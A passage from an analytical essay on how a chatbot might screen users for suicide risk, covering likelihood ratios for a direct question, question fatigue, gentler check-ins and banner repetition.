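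|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Answered yes | 49 | 30 | 61% |
| Answered no | 951 | 20 | 2% |

A yes to the question has a likelihood ratio of 30, compared with 1.9 for an absolutist word. By the thresholds in the earlier table, a yes would justify asking further questions about a plan and alerting a contact chosen by the user, but not calling the police. Among users who said no, the chance is still just high enough to justify a banner, which suggests that a chatbot should not treat a denial as proof of safety.

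The argument for asking users whether they are suicidal is strong when the trigger is something they said, but much weaker when it is a structural marker, because the trigger would occur so often. The counselors in the Dutch helpline study used black-and-white words in 7% of their messages. If ordinary chatbot users did the same, and the words occurred independently from one message to the next, 77% of people who sent 20 messages a week would use one at least once. Asking three-quarters of users this question every week would irritate most of them. They would soon learn to dismiss it without reading it, and someone who later needed it might do the same.

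A chatbot could ask directly about distress only when rare combinations of markers appear, or it could ask something gentler, such as how the person is doing. A gentler question is less intrusive but also less informative, because people who are struggling often say they are fine. Repetition is also a problem for banners, which may be why Anthropic waits about two hours before showing one again.

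The low risk of asking users whether they are in distress also depends on how the chatbot responds when they say yes. If it gives a generic list of helpline numbers or becomes less willing to talk, the person has disclosed something painful and got little in return. Before asking more people, a provider would need to show that its model responds well to those who say yes, including those who refuse to call a helpline.
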